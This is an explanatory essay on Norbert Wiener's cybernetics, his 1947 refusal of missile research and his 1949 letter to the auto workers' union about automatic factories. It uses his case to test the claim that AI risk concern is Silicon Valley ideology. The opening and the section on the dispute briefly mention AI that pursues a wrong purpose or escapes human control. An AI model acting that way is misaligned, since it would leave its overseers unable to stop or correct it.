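# Norbert Wiener's anti-militarist and pro-labor politics, and the charge that AI risk concern is capitalist techno-utopianism

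## Who was Norbert Wiener, and what is he being used to test?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was also one of the first scientists to warn the public that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for people to stop it. After the Second World War he refused to do military research and kept his distance from large corporations. Because he both gave that warning and took these positions, his case bears on the present-day argument over whether worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is essentially an ideology that suits Silicon Valley.

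### The prodigy

Wiener's father, Leo, taught Slavic languages at Harvard and schooled his son at home for much of his childhood. According to MacTutor's *Norbert Wiener*, a University of St Andrews biography, the boy finished high school at eleven, among classmates of eighteen, and entered Tufts College that autumn. He earned a mathematics degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. Leo told the newspapers that his son had no special gift and owed his achievements entirely to good training. Wiener resented this for decades. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he felt his father had publicly taken credit for his successes while leaving him to bear the blame for his failures.

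He went on to Cambridge to study the philosophy of mathematics under Bertrand Russell, who told him he needed to learn more mathematics first. During the First World War he worked on ballistics at an army proving ground in Maryland, so he had not always refused war work. MIT then hired him as an instructor.

Wiener made his early reputation with work on Brownian motion, the erratic path of a tiny particle knocked about by molecules. Nobody can predict where such a particle will go next, but he found a rigorous way to assign probabilities to whole paths. This proved useful twenty years later, because an aircraft dodging gunfire also follows an erratic path.

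### The gun predictor

In September 1940, while Germany was bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered his services. His proposal for a fast electronic computing machine seemed too low a priority to start on. His proposal for a device to help anti-aircraft gunners went ahead, and he developed it with the engineer Julian Bigelow.

The historian of science Peter Galison described the problem in an interview, Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be.

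The simplest guess is that the plane will keep flying straight. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, saw some merit in this guess, because a pilot who weaves spends longer in danger. But once the first shell bursts, the pilot will probably start to dodge. A gunner would have little hope if the pilot could dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs, but Wiener argued that he can't. Too sharp a turn at high speed will knock the pilot out and may break up the plane. Even a gentle turn takes time, because the controls change the plane's acceleration, which must build up into a change of velocity and then of position. A pilot under fire also tends to fly the way his instructors taught him. So the plane's recent path helps predict where it will go next.

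The whole system, predictor and gun together, was meant to run in a cycle:

1. Radar or a human spotter observes the plane and records its path.
2. The predictor works out the statistical pattern of that path and projects it forward by the shell's flight time.
3. The gun turns toward the predicted point.
4. A sensor on the gun measures the error, meaning how far the barrel still lags behind the position it should have reached.
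5. A motor uses that difference to correct the barrel, and the cycle starts again with fresh observations.

Most of the new mathematics was in the second step. Write *x*(*t*) for the plane's position along one direction at time *t*, *L* for the shell's flight time, and *p*(*t*) for the forecast that the device makes at time *t* using only what it has recorded so far. Wiener looked for the forecasting rule that makes the average of

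(*x*(*t* + *L*) − *p*(*t*))²

as small as possible. Squaring keeps a miss to the left from cancelling a miss to the right, and it counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Put this way, the problem belongs to the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics for finding a best function, and it has an explicit answer if one knows the statistics of the paths. There was a catch. A predictor that followed smooth curves very closely would go into oscillation at small bumps, so the best design depended on how rough the flying was likely to be.

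Steps four and five are feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next one. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, used the grease in the gun as an example. In warm weather the grease is soft and the barrel swings easily. When the grease is frozen or full of sand, the same order moves the barrel too slowly. A feedback device measures the lag and adds an extra push, so the gun performs about equally well in either condition. If the push is too hard, though, the barrel swings past its mark, the device pulls it back, and the swings may grow until the gun is useless. Wiener's more everyday example was an elevator ordered to the third floor. The door there should open only if the car has actually arrived, not on a schedule, because otherwise somebody may step into an empty shaft.

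### Did it work?

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor did not work as a weapon. In Najafi and Galison's interview, Galison says that Wiener never got good forecasts more than a couple of seconds ahead, when gunners needed up to twenty. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus for curved flight paths, although the government did use the mathematics for smoothing data. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books says the army picked a simpler system from Bell Laboratories because it wanted something it could mass-produce soon. These accounts are broadly compatible, since an army in a hurry has little reason to wait for a machine that can predict only a couple of seconds ahead. The reviewer also thinks the choice hardly mattered, because the big improvement came in 1944 with the proximity fuse, which let a shell destroy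 a plane without hitting it.

But Galison reports that the officials who saw the device found its two-second forecasts uncanny, as if it were anticipating what a person meant to do. It started blank with every plane and fitted its forecasts to that pilot on that run. Data from one pilot predicted another's flying poorly.

Galison's larger claim is that Wiener came to think about everybody the way he had first thought about an enemy pilot. Wiener could not see or question the pilot, so he treated pilot and plane together as a "black box", something known only by what goes in and what comes out. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was a nervous hand, a design flaw or the wind. Wiener then treated his own side's gunner, who also had reaction times and delays, in the same way. Pilot and gunner became two self-correcting mechanisms in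 a single system.

That is an interpretation, and Wiener's own account was slightly different. In a passage from his memoirs that MacTutor quotes, he described cybernetics as a continuous development from his early work on Brownian motion. Both accounts can be right, because the mathematics predated the war but the habit of describing people and machines in the same terms seems to have come from the gun project.

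### From guns to cybernetics

Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that engineers had relied on feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines, and that household thermostats use it too. He thinks cybernetics began by generalizing the idea as far as it would go.

Wiener first guessed that the human nervous system runs on feedback. When somebody picks up a pencil, he argued, he doesn't choose which muscles to contract, and he usually couldn't name them. He wills the pencil up, and his nervous system keeps shrinking the gap between hand and pencil. To do that, it needs information about the size of the gap at each moment. If the guess was right, the nervous system should be able to fail the way a badly adjusted gun fails. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there were patients who reach for an object, overshoot,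 and swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth immediately said there were. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often goes with injury to the cerebellum. This is good evidence for the guess, because Wiener and Bigelow predicted the condition from engineering before they knew it existed.

In 1943 the three men published a paper that defined purposeful behavior as behavior one can interpret as directed to a goal, whether in an animal or a machine. The philosopher Richard Taylor later objected that the definition ruled out nothing, since even a clock's happening to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve could count as purposeful. In Najafi and Galison's account, Wiener and a colleague accepted that even a rigged roulette wheel is purposeful, but called it passive, whereas a guided missile actively corrects itself. Taylor has a point about ordinary language, and the clock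 still looks like a problem for the definition. But the broad definition let Wiener describe a machine as pursuing a goal without supposing that it has a mind or wants anything, and his later warnings depend on that.

In 1947 Wiener named the subject "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "governor". He used the name for the whole theory of control and communication in machines and living things. He treated control and communication together because he considered control a kind of communication. Whoever gives an order to a person or a machine sends a message, and needs one back to know that the order took effect.

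Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* became a best seller despite its equations. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal, quoted by MacTutor, called it "a badly organised work" full of misprints and mathematical mistakes, and thought it sad that Wiener owed most of his fame to it. Wiener used that fame to speak publicly about weapons, factories and automation. By automation he meant replacing human work, including routine judgment, with self-regulating machines.

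These are the dates that matter for his politics and his warnings:

- 1947: *The Atlantic Monthly* prints "A Scientist Rebels", his open letter refusing to help with guided missiles.
- 1948: He publishes *Cybernetics*.
- 1949: He writes to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, about automatic factories.
- 1950: He publishes *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a version of his ideas for general readers.
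- 1954: A reorganized and less political second edition of that book comes out.
- 1960: The journal *Science* publishes his paper on the moral and technical consequences of automation.
- 1964: His last book on the subject, *God & Golem, Inc.*, appears, and he dies in Stockholm in March.

### The dispute

AI risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, by escaping human control or through human misuse. AI safety is the research field and movement that grew up around this view from about 2000. A person can hold the view without any connection to the field. Wiener never belonged to the field, since he died decades before it existed.

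Some critics treat AI risk concern as an outgrowth of Silicon Valley capitalism. They think the people who fear an all-powerful machine and the people who hope to sell one share the same techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will by itself bring about a near-perfect society. One name for this outlook is the Californian ideology, which Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined in 1995 for Silicon Valley's mix of counterculture, free-market belief and faith in technology. A newer name is TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for seven movements that they treat as one bundle. Wiener doesn't fit this account easily, because he voiced the concern before Silicon Valley had its name and opposed both the military and the corporations of his day.

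How awkward Wiener is for the charge depends partly on whether he was a precursor of today's AI safety researchers or an ancestor. A precursor held a similar idea earlier, while an ancestor passed the idea on to the people who hold it now. Wiener believed he had invented the word "cybernetics", then found out that the French physicist Ampère had used it for political science more than a century before. Ampère was a precursor, since Wiener took nothing from him. Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted to reduce reasoning to calculation, was an ancestor. Wiener inherited his problems but not his answers, calling him "the intellectual ancestor of the ideas of this book" and saying in the same passage that his own views were very far from Leibniz's.

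If Wiener was only a precursor, his life shows that a man hostile to military and corporate power could arrive at the worry on his own. If he was an ancestor, people in AI safety today got some of their worry from him, but they could have done so without adopting his other views, just as Wiener took up Leibniz's problems without adopting Leibniz's views.

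## What did Wiener refuse in 1947, and why?

After Hiroshima, probably in 1946, a researcher working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company wrote to Wiener to ask for a copy of a paper. Wiener had written it during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that commissioned weapons research. He refused to send it, and The Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels".

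The Atlantic's editor did not name the company. Mathieu Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, says it was Boeing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), the request came from the Air Force, but the Atlantic introduced the correspondent as a company scientist. Wiener (1956), in *I Am a Mathematician*, the second volume of his memoirs, placed the episode in autumn 1944. He must have written the letter later, because it discusses Hiroshima, though his worry probably began in 1944.

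The idea of publishing the letter came from a colleague with a flair for journalism, who told Wiener to send it to the Atlantic after Wiener showed it to him. Wiener later admitted that he might have hesitated if he had thought about how deeply he was committing himself, while the colleague was committing himself to nothing.

### The symposium

Wiener had already promised to speak at a meeting on automatic computing machines, which Howard Aiken of Harvard was organizing with the Navy. Then an acquaintance in California, without asking him, put his name forward to run or advise a computing project there. The project formally belonged to the Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, but Wiener expected the military to take up all its capacity for years. The job would also have involved secrecy, a police examination of his opinions and a lot of administration. He declined, and he concedes in the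 memoir that he would probably have done so anyway, since he didn't fancy himself as an administrator.

Wiener felt that he couldn't keep one military connection after turning down another. About two weeks before the meeting he asked Aiken to release him, and he understood that there would be no publicity. Aiken crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programs, including the copies that went to the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this was connected to the Atlantic letter, and he said that it was, so this part of his protest became public more or less by accident. Aiken concluded that Wiener was plotting to discredit him.

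The meeting took place at Harvard, although Strand, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, puts it at MIT. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, a 1947 report, states that Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance sponsored the meeting, which ran from January 7 to 10 in Harvard's new Computation Laboratory. *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, a story in Harvard's student newspaper, also places it at Harvard, as does Wiener. Both universities are in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and many MIT people attended, which may explain Strand's mistake.

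Most of the papers on the program dealt with memory devices, coding and numerical methods, and the economist Wassily Leontief spoke about the relations between industries. But a rear admiral gave one of the opening addresses, one speaker discussed firing tables, and the visitors saw a preview of a calculator bound for a Navy proving ground. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the gun predictor, registered to attend. Hardly any of the papers were about weapons, so by staying away Wiener was objecting to who was paying.

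### The argument of the letter

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) started from a custom he respected, that scholars give scientific information to anybody who seriously wants it. He thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the custom unsafe, because they showed that providing information "is not a necessarily innocent act". On this view, scientists can still share information, but they have to consider who is asking and what for.

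His next premise came from the experience of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. He argued that in any investigation of that kind, the scientist ends up giving unlimited power to the people he is least inclined to trust with it. His memoir gives some support for this. It says that policy makers ignored the qualms of the scientists who knew most about the bomb, and that a suggestion to show the Japanese a test explosion in the South Pacific was flatly rejected. The administrators had also spent billions of dollars that they would someday have to justify to Congress, so they had a personal interest in a bomb that had visibly helped to end the war. Wiener offers no document showing that this interest swayed anyone. But his premise requires only that the builders lose control over how others use the weapon, which did happen.

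Wiener then claimed that, in the present state of civilization, spreading information about a weapon makes it "practically certain" that somebody will use it. This is too strong. He himself recalls in the memoir that international morality had kept the Germans from using poison gas against cities, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a weaker premise would have been enough. If handing over a paper creates a substantial chance of mass killing, that is already a good reason to hesitate.

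His last premise was that guided missiles can in practice only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and give civilians at home no protection. Taken literally this is wrong, because a missile that chases a bomber protects the people underneath, which was the purpose of his own wartime predictor. He seems to have had long-range missiles in mind, since he described the controlled missile as a still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb and to germ warfare. The claim is much more plausible for long-range missiles, because having them does not stop the enemy's from landing. The obvious reply is deterrence, because a country that can strike back may never have to. Wiener thought possession would instead endanger Americans by encouraging "the tragic insolence" of the military mind, but he gave no argument for this.

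### Censoring himself while attacking secrecy

In the same letter Wiener attacked military secrecy. During the war, agencies had kept scientists from talking to one another, sometimes even when they were on the same project. He warned that continuing this in peacetime would lead to the total irresponsibility of the scientist and eventually to the death of science. This complaint seems at odds with his own decision to withhold a paper. Wiener granted that his position might sound arbitrary, but answered, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

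Wiener was consistent about who should decide what scientific work is used for. An agency that divides up a project so that nobody sees the whole prevents scientists from judging its purpose, while a scientist deciding whether to withhold a result has to make that judgment. This doesn't show that scientists will decide well, and a mathematician who trusted the generals could follow the same principle and send them everything. Wiener apparently accepted this, since he wrote that he was circulating the letter so that other scientists could make "their own independent decisions".

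The practical problem is harder, because Wiener's own view of secrecy implies that he could no more keep his work secret indefinitely than governments could keep theirs. He points out in the memoir that armies in the field use ciphers good for an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but never ciphers they expect to last forever. He thought the same was true of the atomic bomb, and that secrecy was "at once very necessary and, in the long run, quite impossible".

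For a while Wiener considered suppressing his work on computing machines and automatic control, but he gave up the idea because other people were bound to reach the same results and might care less about the dangers. In a passage of *Cybernetics*, reprinted online as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that suppression would only leave the field to the "most irresponsible" engineers. He thought it better to make sure that a large public understood what was coming, and to keep one's own work in areas remote from war, such as physiology.

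By 1948, Wiener's policy was to withhold particular results from people he didn't trust and to publicize the general ideas along with their dangers. These two aims are consistent as long as one can tell a weapon result from a general idea. That is very hard with the mathematics of prediction, because it works on aircraft and on many other things.

### What can one refusal achieve?

Wiener conceded in the letter that the researcher could get the paper with enough effort, and pointed to the government organization that owned it. His protest was only "pro forma". Any delay to the missile project was probably no longer than the time needed to request the paper from Washington.

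There are two ways to defend him. One is that he didn't want to take part. He wrote that he had no desire to participate in bombing or poisoning defenseless people, and someone who feels that way has a reason to decline even if another person will step in. This can be reconciled with *Cybernetics*, where his reason for not suppressing anything is that others will step in. There he was asking what would happen to the field, not what he himself should do.

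The other defense is that the refusal was really a way to get attention, so what matters is whether anybody listened. Wiener wrote that he rejoiced that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an opportunity to raise a serious moral issue. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* says he urged other scientists to join him, which is a little stronger than what he wrote.

The New York Review of Books' reviewer says the letter made Wiener as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy. Strand reports that it made a big impression on scientists in Schenectady, New York, where General Electric had its research laboratory. Many in the scientists' movement for control of atomic weapons admired him, but some found the vow disturbing because they thought knowledge belonged to the whole world. Kurt Vonnegut, whose brother Bernard was a scientist at General Electric, wrote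 a story about a Professor Barnhouse who can destroy buildings with his mind. The military wants to use him as a superweapon, so he disappears and promises to enforce the recommendations of the United Nations himself. Barnhouse can dictate terms because the generals lack his power. Wiener had less leverage, since any competent mathematician who had his paper could have used it.

Scientists who admired Wiener's refusal did not necessarily refuse work themselves. The Atlantic's editor described his indignation as typical of many American scientists, but did so while introducing his letter. Wiener was gloomier in "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", a follow-up published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 1948 and quoted by Strand. He wrote that the scientist was turning into a "morally irresponsible stooge in a science factory" even faster than he had expected. He still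 saw no reason to give his results to an army officer or to "the kept scientist of a great corporation" if he thought they would not serve science and humanity. In 1947 he had named only "irresponsible militarists" as the people to keep his work from, so he had since added corporations.

### A criticism from the left

Some of the best objections to Wiener came from the socialist James Fenwick, who wrote two columns about the letter for Labor Action, a Trotskyist newspaper, in the spring of 1947. In the first, *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), he called the letter the credo of an honest and courageous man and agreed that the military had taken over nearly all serious research. He also gave a less noble reason for part of the scientists' discontent, which was that they disliked being ordered around. General Groves, the head of the bomb project, had complained that scientists didn't know how to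 give orders or take them.

A week later Fenwick turned to the weaknesses:

- Nobody can tell which discoveries will be useful to an army in the future. If Wiener suppresses some of his results for that reason, why not all of them?
- How can he condemn missiles for killing civilians and condone ordinary bombing of whole districts, which does the same thing? And why is it moral to kill a civilian once he has put on a uniform?
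- Scientists, including Einstein, told the government what nuclear fission could do and pushed for the atomic program against the "bureaucratic myopia" of the top officers. So why blame the military?

The first objection is the strongest, and Wiener never really answered it. His later policy of working on physiology makes a result less likely to help an army, but it gives no rule for deciding which results to withhold.

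The second is partly unfair, because Wiener doesn't condone area bombing anywhere in the letter. He also answered part of it, but only in the memoir. He agreed that for the people killed, there is very little difference between an atomic bomb and the older kind of bombardment, but he argued that waging war now took far fewer people. Earlier wars needed the prolonged will of millions, whereas a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. War had moved, at least potentially, from "national effort" to "private conspiracy". This is a real reason to treat some weapons differently, and it doesn't depend on some victims mattering more than others, but it doesn't answer Fenwick's question about soldiers.

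On the third point, Wiener partly came to agree with Fenwick. By 1956 he blamed scientific administrators, including men he called the "popes and cardinals of applied science", as well as the officers. He still maintained that ordinary working scientists had little power and little wish for destruction. That may be true of most of them, but it doesn't apply to those who lobbied for the bomb.

Fenwick mainly complained that Wiener had misunderstood the cause. He argued that science had always depended on the ruling class for money, and that only big business and the state could now afford it. Harvard, MIT and Columbia alone had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war. He therefore called an individual's refusal "a brave but utopian gesture" and said that only socialism would end modern war. His prediction about money has held up well. But the Soviet Union was just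 as eager for missiles and bombs, which contradicts his claim about socialism, though a Trotskyist would deny that the Soviet Union was socialist. Either way, a left-wing critic in 1947 already thought that Wiener opposed the military without opposing capitalism enough.

### Was he consistent?

Wiener had not been a conscientious objector. He did research in both world wars and enlisted as a common soldier in the First, and he told his parents he would be "a pretty cheap kind of a swine" if he were willing to serve only as an officer. During the Second, Vannevar Bush sent him to see the chemist Harold Urey, who wanted help separating uranium isotopes for the atomic bomb. Wiener showed no particular enthusiasm and heard nothing more about it. He was busy with his predictors and didn't think he was specially qualified for Urey's problem, and he doesn't claim to have refused on moral grounds.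 He was later very glad to have had no share in the bomb.

None of this makes the letter hypocritical, since the letter is about what he had learned from Hiroshima. His conduct afterwards is a better test. Around the time of the letter, he spoke about his prediction theory at a Princeton bicentennial meeting, knowing that the theory could have military uses. He says he counted on the abstractness of the talk and "the natural inertia of many of my colleagues" to prevent any immediate harm, which was a weak safeguard.

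In 1949 Wiener published his wartime mathematics of prediction as a book, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. A reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) traces the book to a report of February 1, 1942, for the National Defense Research Committee. That report was probably the paper he had refused to send, since he wrote it during the war for the right committee, on a subject that a missile designer would want. But the match is unproven, because Wiener gives no title in the letter, may have written other papers for the committee, and describes the request in his memoir as one for his "newer work".

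If it was the same paper, anyone, including Boeing, could buy in a bookshop what Wiener had publicly withheld two years earlier. In his defense, the vow in the letter covered only future work, and the government already owned the report and could give it to any contractor. Publishing it also helped everyone else catch up, which fits his hatred of military secrecy. But he had also written that spreading information about a weapon makes its use almost certain. He could reply that the book was general mathematics, but the paper was just as general when the researcher asked for it. He seems to have objected to personally helping a missile project.

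Wiener never extended the refusal to his employer, and he kept working at MIT while it took military money. The director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics chaired a session at the symposium Wiener withdrew from. Wiener also didn't cut off friends who chose differently. When the mathematician John von Neumann began building a computer at Princeton in 1946, Wiener recommended Bigelow to him as an engineer. According to The New York Review of Books, the two saw little of each other after von Neumann accepted government money for his research and Wiener refused it, but they continued to respect each other. This could be called a compromise, but it was consistent with Wiener's view that scientists should decide for themselves.

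### A pacifist, or an opponent of particular weapons?

Wiener objected to weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately and to the people in charge of them, but he was not a pacifist in the usual sense of rejecting all war. He never disowned the gun predictor. He was glad that the war with Japan ended without the heavy American losses of an invasion, and he thought Americans had to defend themselves against Soviet spying to protect their national existence.

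Triclot says that until the Korean War, Wiener often wrote against the hydrogen bomb and the arms race, and for an international agreement on atomic energy. Triclot doesn't find these positions very original, since they broadly matched those of the Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the bomb project. Triclot also lists a 1947 article in which Wiener called the armed services unfit "almoners" for science, meaning the wrong people to hand out its money, and a 1950 Atlantic article, "H-Bomb: Too Damn Close".

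Wiener makes his fullest case against the arms race in the memoir. By using the bomb, he argued, the United States had shown every other country that its independence depended on getting one quickly, and that the research would succeed. Any rival would therefore build its own bomb and spy on the Americans while doing so. In their place, he thought, Americans would do the same, and would treat a spy like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed secrets from the bomb project to the Soviet Union, as a national hero. Wiener says he never took seriously the official assurances that the American lead would last many years. The Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, but he was writing in 1956, with the benefit of hindsight.

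Wiener also thought that using the bomb on Japan had damaged the United States' moral prestige in Asia, where many people suspected that Americans would not have dropped it on white enemies. He wondered whether they were partly right, but admitted that the bomb was ready only after Germany's defeat, so we can't tell from the history whether they were.

In practice, however, his position after 1947 was close to pacifism. Armies can use most applied mathematics. Because Wiener would not help "irresponsible militarists" and thought most militarists were irresponsible, he had to turn down nearly all military work. But unlike a pacifist, who would also have had to refuse in 1940, he left himself room to judge each case.

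### What the refusal cost

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) reports the view of Ronald Kline, a historian of engineering at Cornell, that Wiener's principles hurt his career. He avoided Department of Defense grants and missed the acclaim that more military work might have brought him. Cybernetics in the United States came to be based at two military-funded laboratories, MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and the University of Illinois's Biological Computer Laboratory. When MIT set up a cybernetics unit, it chose Jerome Wiesner rather than Wiener to lead it.

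Wiener does seem to have lost institutional power, though he may not have wanted much of it, given what he said about administration when he turned down the job in California. The claim that he lost acclaim is less convincing, because the refusal made him a celebrity and *Cybernetics* soon added to his fame. The field didn't go without funding either, since the military paid for cybernetics without him.

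Triclot thinks the refusal changed the content of the science. Most of the money for computers came from military agencies, so Wiener left computing and worked on projects such as intelligent artificial limbs for disabled people. In Triclot's view, the alliance with biology and the social sciences was a way to escape the militarization of research, and cybernetics was meant as a more democratic model for science. He adds that this partly explains why artificial intelligence and cybernetics separated in the mid-1950s.

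The timing only partly supports him. In 1943, while happily doing war research, Wiener was already working with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, so his interest in biology can't have started as an escape from military work. The refusal may well explain why he stayed with biology and gave up computers.

The decline of cybernetics in the United States also has other explanations. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had moved to MIT with a brilliant young group to work with Wiener, which suggests that Wiener's refusal hadn't driven away the people he most needed. In 1951 Wiener abruptly broke off all contact with them after an accusation from his family. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books considers the accusation baseless and thinks the break ended Wiener's hopes of uniting cybernetics with biology.

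The same reviewer also gives a technical reason. Wiener mostly worked with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published a theory of communication in zeros and ones, which was clearer and easier to use, and within ten years digital computers had made most of the older machines obsolete. Engineers learned Shannon's theory and forgot cybernetics. A few defense grants to Wiener probably would not have prevented that.

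## What did Wiener ask of the labor unions?

Wiener could refuse military work on his own, but he could not stop companies from building automatic factories. He had realized during the war that a fast computing machine could control a whole factory, and he expected this to put a great many people out of work. Once he had decided to publicize the danger instead of suppressing his research, the unions seemed the obvious people to tell. Noble, in *Forces of Production*, a history of factory automation, reports that Wiener had covered the textile strikes in Lawrence, Massachusetts, as a young journalist and by his own account came to sympathize with the labor movement.

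### The first approaches

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener says he reached "one or two persons high up in the CIO", the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation whose unions organized whole industries rather than single crafts. They listened intelligently and sympathetically, but neither he nor they could get the idea any further. He blamed the background of the typical union official, who went straight from the exacting life of a workman to that of an administrator. Such officials knew all about wage disputes but had never had a chance to study the larger questions on which the existence of labor depended. People with a broader education seldom wanted a union career, and the unions didn't particularly want them either.

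Wiener later described two contacts from the mid-1940s, an intellectual adviser with little authority over union members and a high official of the typographers' union. The main typographers' union belonged to the CIO's rival, the American Federation of Labor, so the two books may not describe quite the same people. According to Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, Wiener warned the typographers that machines would take over their trade within a generation, which they did. Wiener found plenty of good will but "an absolute block" to passing his ideas on to the workers.

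His explanation is a little condescending. These were years of enormous strikes, and a union official whose members were on strike had a decent reason to put off a problem that might arrive in ten years. Wiener also had no automatic factory to show anybody.

Wiener was already describing his CIO contacts in 1947, when he wrote *Cybernetics*, so Noble can't be right that these first contacts came in 1949, after a company had asked Wiener for help. He went to the unions before he had received any corporate offer.

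### The offer from industry

Noble found in Wiener's papers that in the spring of 1949 Philip Alger, of General Electric's industrial controls department in Schenectady, visited Wiener to invite him to give a talk and to ask for advice on servomechanisms, which are powered devices that correct their own position, like the motor that turned the gun in Wiener's wartime project. Wiener refused. In May Edward Lynch, from the company's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, invited him to lecture to the control engineers there, and he refused again.

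On August 13, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) introduced himself and said that "one of the leading industrial corporations" had asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms. He had turned the company down "unconditionally". He doesn't name it, but General Electric fits the description.

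Then he told Reuther what he would have advised. The design is simple enough to describe in a few lines:

1. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments measure what is going on in the factory and turn it into numbers.
2. A small, cheap, fast computer takes in the numbers and works out what to do.
3. Its output turns shafts and moves other equipment.
4. More instruments check where the shafts have actually gone and send this back to the computer.

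This is the same loop as in the gun predictor, but it controls a factory instead of a gun. It was so threatening because one machine could do many jobs. A skilled person would "tape" the machine, or program it as we would now say, for each new industrial purpose. The hardware would stay the same, so manufacturers could mass-produce it. Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and the example he gave the head of the auto workers' union was the automobile assembly line.

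Wiener guessed that a critical situation was bound to arise under any conditions in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war drew workers into the services and industry had to replace them immediately, a concentrated effort to do so might produce large-scale industrial unemployment within two years.

### What Reuther could do about it

Wiener's basic request was only that the union take enough interest in the replacement of human judgment by machines to form a policy on it. He also offered Reuther two quite different courses of action, promised to back either one loyally, and asked for nothing in return.

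The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organization dedicated to the benefit of labor. Or, if Reuther thought it best, the union could try to suppress the ideas completely.

Neither course looks very practical. A union would need capital, engineers and customers to manufacture control machines, and the customers would be the same companies it bargained with. The profits would also be hard to keep. Wiener warned in the letter that the ideas were "very much in the air", so other firms would soon build similar machines and push the price down. Suppression would be even harder, because neither Reuther nor Wiener could keep General Electric from working on automatic control.

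Wiener knew this, so he described his position as a dilemma. If he gave the design to industry, he would help sell labor "down the river". If he stood aside, somebody less friendly to organized labor would develop it. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would probably have to give the ideas to an industrial group with as liberal and honest a labor policy as he could find. He admitted that he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

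Wiener had been content to refuse the missile researcher a paper, even though he knew the researcher could get it elsewhere. But on the automatic factory, he wrote that a negative attitude was "manifestly not enough". This was probably because he could imagine people he would trust with an automatic factory, but not with a guided missile, so it mattered who developed the factory first.

The argument that somebody worse will do it anyway is dangerous because nearly any engineer can use it to justify nearly any job. It remains respectable in Wiener's case because he set a standard for whom he would help, found that no company he knew met it, and didn't lower it.

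He was right that industry would go ahead without him. According to Noble, engineers at General Electric had by then built a system called record-playback. A skilled machinist made a part once while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and the machine could then make more parts from the tape. Many managers disliked still depending on the machinist and preferred numerical control, in which somebody in an office writes the instructions. General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Earl Troup, one of its engineers, later explained that the new method gave management control, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

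Wiener's refusal therefore deprived the company of some advice and a couple of lectures. But the story also supports his belief that it matters who develops a machine, since both systems automated the same work and one of them would have left the machinist a much larger role.

### The slave-labor argument

In the letter, Wiener told Reuther that any labor competing with slave labor, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical", must accept the working conditions of slave labor. He had already made this argument in *Cybernetics*, and he made it most fully in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whether or not it has feelings.

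Wiener compared machines to slaves because of their effect on wages. An employer who can get a job done by machine has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. He didn't mean that machines suffer. In *Cybernetics* he pointed out that using mechanical slaves avoids the demoralizing effects of human cruelty, and that it might be good for them to take over menial work.

We can write this as a ceiling on the wage. Let *P* be the price of the machine, *T* the number of years it lasts, *R* its yearly running cost and *N* the number of workers it replaces. Ignoring interest, the most an employer will pay one of those workers per year is

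*w* = (*P*/*T* + *R*) / *N*

In a made-up example, three workers each earn $3,000 a year. A machine that does the work of all three costs $20,000, lasts five years and takes $2,000 a year to run. It costs $4,000 + $2,000 = $6,000 a year, or $2,000 for each worker it replaces. The employer saves $3,000 a year by buying the machine, unless the workers accept a pay cut of a third.

Now suppose mass production brings the price down to $5,000. The yearly cost falls to $3,000 and the ceiling falls to $1,000 per worker. If nobody can live on less than $1,500, no livable wage will save these jobs. Wiener made this point about the steam shovel, writing that a laborer with a pick and shovel could not live on any wage low enough to compete with one. A machine can undercut wages further than slave labor can, because a slave owner has to feed the slave.

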